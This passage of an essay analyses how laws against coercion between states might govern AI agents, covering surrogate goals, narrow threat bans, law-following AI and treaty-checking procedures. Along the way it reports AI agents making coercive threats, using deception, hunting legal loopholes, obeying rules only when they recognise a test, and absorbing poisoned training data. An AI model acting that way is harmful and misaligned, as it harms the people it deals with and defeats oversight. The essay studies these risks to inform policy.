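Two of the rules conflict over non-renewal. The freedom to withdraw cooperation allows the company not to renew, but the rule on protected choices forbids using non-renewal to obtain medical records. The rule on protected choices should prevail, because the list of those choices is short and the company can still refuse to renew for any other reason, such as unpaid bills. If the agent had instead demanded a price increase that cost the resident 30, the list would not apply and she would have no protection against non-renewal, much as a state has none when its neighbour lets a trade agreement expire.

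The joint refusal depends heavily on coordination. If only one company refuses her, she can buy from another, so I assume she loses 70 only if all five refuse. If the agents decide independently, each must be about 84% likely to refuse for the chance of all five refusing to reach 43%. If they act as a group, the group needs to be only 43% likely to refuse. This supports treating a coordinated refusal as one act.

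Even patchy enforcement can change her decision. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that the agent will carry out its threat, she expects to lose 42 by refusing, so she gives in. If the risk of a fine lowers that chance to 40%, she can hold out, though she still expects to lose 28. A notice period may protect her better. If it gives her time to find another supplier and reduces her loss from 70 to 20, she can refuse even when she is certain that the agent will carry out the threat.

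Making the agreement void makes her more likely to give in, although it also reduces what the company can expect to gain. If she sees a 50% chance that a court will fully reverse the deal, she loses only 15 on average by giving in, so she gives in once q is above 21%. Voiding the agreement should therefore come with a penalty for the company. Otherwise, the worst outcome for a company that makes such threats is having to return what it took.

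Oesterheld and colleagues propose a different kind of protection, called a surrogate goal. The resident would instruct her own agent to care about something harmless to her, such as the company burning its own money, as much as it cares about sabotage that would cost the company the same amount. The company could then threaten to burn money instead. Her agent would give in as often as before, but if it refused and the company carried out the threat, she would lose nothing.

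The researchers tested four ways of giving agents such a goal, using 101 scenarios. A simple instruction worked poorly. Additional training made agents respond to the harmless threat much as they would to the real one. So did using separate prompts to detect the harmless threat, translate it into an ordinary one and respond to the translation. Surrogate goals have the considerable advantage of needing no agreement about which threats are lawful. But they don't protect the resident's medical records, and they work only if the company believes her agent has the goal.

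### Why a ban should be narrow

The ban on threats of force has a fairly clear core, and even governments accused of breaking the ban accept that it exists. The law on economic coercion has no such core, so each government has been able to interpret "coerce" in its own favour. This suggests that a ban for AI agents should cover only what a judge can identify quickly: threats of violence, sabotage or breach of contract, and penalties attached to a listed choice.

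The case for a narrow ban is stronger for agents than for states, because human officials overlook many trivial breaches, while an agent might apply a rule to every message it sends. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, discuss this problem using European data protection law. If software monitored compliance everywhere, rules that authorities rarely enforce could have effects that legislators never intended. A broad ban on "pressure" could likewise stop an agent from telling a supplier that it has found a cheaper one.

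### Where the pressure goes instead

A ban on one means of pressure leaves others available. The UN Charter banned threats of force but not embargoes, and governments with large markets have often used embargoes. The ban did not necessarily cause this, since embargoes are much older than the Charter. An agent that compares all the available ways to reach a goal would probably switch to a permitted one faster than a government would. In the illustration, a company that may not threaten sabotage can put the same pressure on the resident by threatening non-renewal.

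A ban on threats alone would also permit deception, which raised approvals far more than coercion did in the experiment by Smith and colleagues. The ban could therefore move agents from a weak method to a stronger one.

Agents might also look for gaps in the rules. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite a study in which AI models could not yet reliably find "legal zero-days" (undiscovered weaknesses in legal frameworks). This is only mildly reassuring, because models improve quickly and one success could spread to every copy of an agent.

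Legislators could widen the ban each time agents find a new method, but they would soon have the broad, vague rule they had tried to avoid. Making people less dependent on any one agent would be better. Notice periods, a choice of suppliers and the right to take one's data elsewhere all reduce the harm an agent can threaten to do, whether or not the threat is lawful.

### A procedure where no definition exists

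Clear rules will not cover some cases, such as the joint refusal when the agents demand more money. States had the same problem with economic coercion. The European Union responded by listing factors and setting out a procedure, without waiting for agreement on a precise definition.

The following procedure for agents is an inference, not a published proposal. A person or agent that received a doubtful demand from an agent could complain to an independent body. Until the body decided, the company whose agent made the demand would have to keep the service running and preserve the agent's records, while the customer kept paying the usual price. The body would decide within days and publish its reasons. The temporary order to keep the service running would matter most, because an agent can carry out its threat in seconds.

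Customers could abuse this by complaining whenever a contract was about to end. The body could limit the delay to a few weeks and charge people who complained in bad faith.

Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that their tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases before any dispute arises, so that agents would have examples to follow. It might decide whether a discount for medical records is a penalty, or whether day-by-day contracts are an attempt to avoid the notice period.

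They also warn that such a tribunal could drift from what its founding governments wanted, which might lead some of them to leave. One powerful member could also disable the tribunal, as the United States did with the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body. No single company or government should be able to do the same to a body that supervises agents.

### Why copy a law that states break?

One objection to all six rules is that they come from weakly enforced law. If the rules cannot restrain governments, they seem unlikely to restrain agents that may be faster and harder to identify.

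A rule can be sound even if its enforcement is poor. A developer can try to design an agent that refuses to make illegal threats, whereas no one can design a president to obey Article 2(4). *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes agents that are loyal to their principals but refuse to break the law for them. Such an agent would not need to fear a court to obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies that paper's central innovation as the idea that agents could bear legal duties without having the full rights of legal persons.

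Treaty-following AI applies the idea to agreements between states. The agent would follow its government's instructions unless they violated a particular treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi propose that the treaty remain binding only on states, with its text setting technical limits on what the agent will do rather than giving it legal duties of its own. They focus on agents that governments use, but note that companies could also agree on common standards for their agents, for example to rule out industrial sabotage.

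The idea is most useful for governments, because lawsuits and fines deter them less than they deter companies. The conscience of government staff is now also a partial check, since an official may refuse an illegal order or leak it to a newspaper. An agent that simply obeys would remove that check. Maas and Olasunkanmi report research in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

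Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually declined to coerce in the experiment by Smith and colleagues, which is some evidence that models can refuse. Three other models nearly always made threats, so a rule would protect people only if all the major developers trained their agents to follow it.

### How an agent would check a rule

Maas and Olasunkanmi describe one way in which an agent could check a planned action against a treaty:

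1. The agent looks for anything in its goal or its plan that might break the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provision and works out the plausible readings.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other law or the tribunal's earlier decisions and ranks the readings.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach.
5. It refuses if that risk is higher than the treaty allows, and otherwise proceeds.

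*Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap, because the procedure assumes that an AI system can reflect on a legal question and decide to refuse. The evidence for that assumption is mixed. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in a leading international law competition for students. The judges gave the arguments average to superior scores and praised their clarity, but found their legal analysis weaker. In other experiments, the lawyers Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could correctly describe the method for identifying customary law but did not follow it. The models relied on sources such as reports by non-profit organisations when they should have looked at what states do and believe.

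Training may also fail in ways that tests do not reveal. A model might follow the rule only when it recognises a test. A government also has no simple way to confirm that a rival is using the agent it promised. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider today's agents too unreliable for their own proposal. Training therefore only partly answers the objection. It could reduce the need for enforcement, but someone would still have to inspect agents and punish companies that cheat.

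### Why vague rules become the harder problem

If developers manage to train agents to obey, the wording of the rules becomes more important. If a rule forbids cutting off power before a contract expires, an agent can follow it by checking a date. If the rule only forbids coercion, the agent has to choose between theories that have divided lawyers for decades. An agent that followed Helal would allow a ruinous but lawful refusal to trade, while one that followed the severity test would not.

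Maas and Olasunkanmi distinguish the "best" reading of a treaty, which a neutral judge would reach, from a "defensible" reading that favours one side. Government lawyers often look for a defensible reading, and governments would probably want their agents to do the same. Two agents could then both obey a rule against coercion and each conclude that the other was breaking it. Some training methods also make models agree too readily with their users, so an agent might accept a strained reading that suits its principal. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge the opposite danger, that an agent might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and act on them.

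Much of the law relies on a vague standard, whether somebody behaved reasonably, and the workshop proceedings describe a study that compared how people and language models apply it. When judging whether failing to take a precaution was negligent, both gave more weight to how common the precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness. Other studies found differences between people and models, which sometimes depended on the model. Agents might therefore be able to learn a vague standard where people broadly agree about cases, but governments have no such agreement about economic coercion, so an agent would have no common judgment to learn.

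A rule that refers to customary practice is also vulnerable because interested parties can try to change what agents believe the practice is. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a network of pro-Russian websites that published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims at least a third of the time. A government could use the same method to spread false accounts of what states accept as lawful. A written rule that agents read from one authenticated source would be harder to corrupt.

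It would therefore make sense to train agents on the clear rules and have them refer doubtful cases to people. An agent that consulted someone about every message would be too slow to be useful, so how readily it stops to ask should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Wrongly postponing a price increase loses the company a little money, but a resident whose power is wrongly cut off in January may be without heat before anyone reads her complaint. In her case, an agent with even a small doubt should keep the power on until a person has decided.
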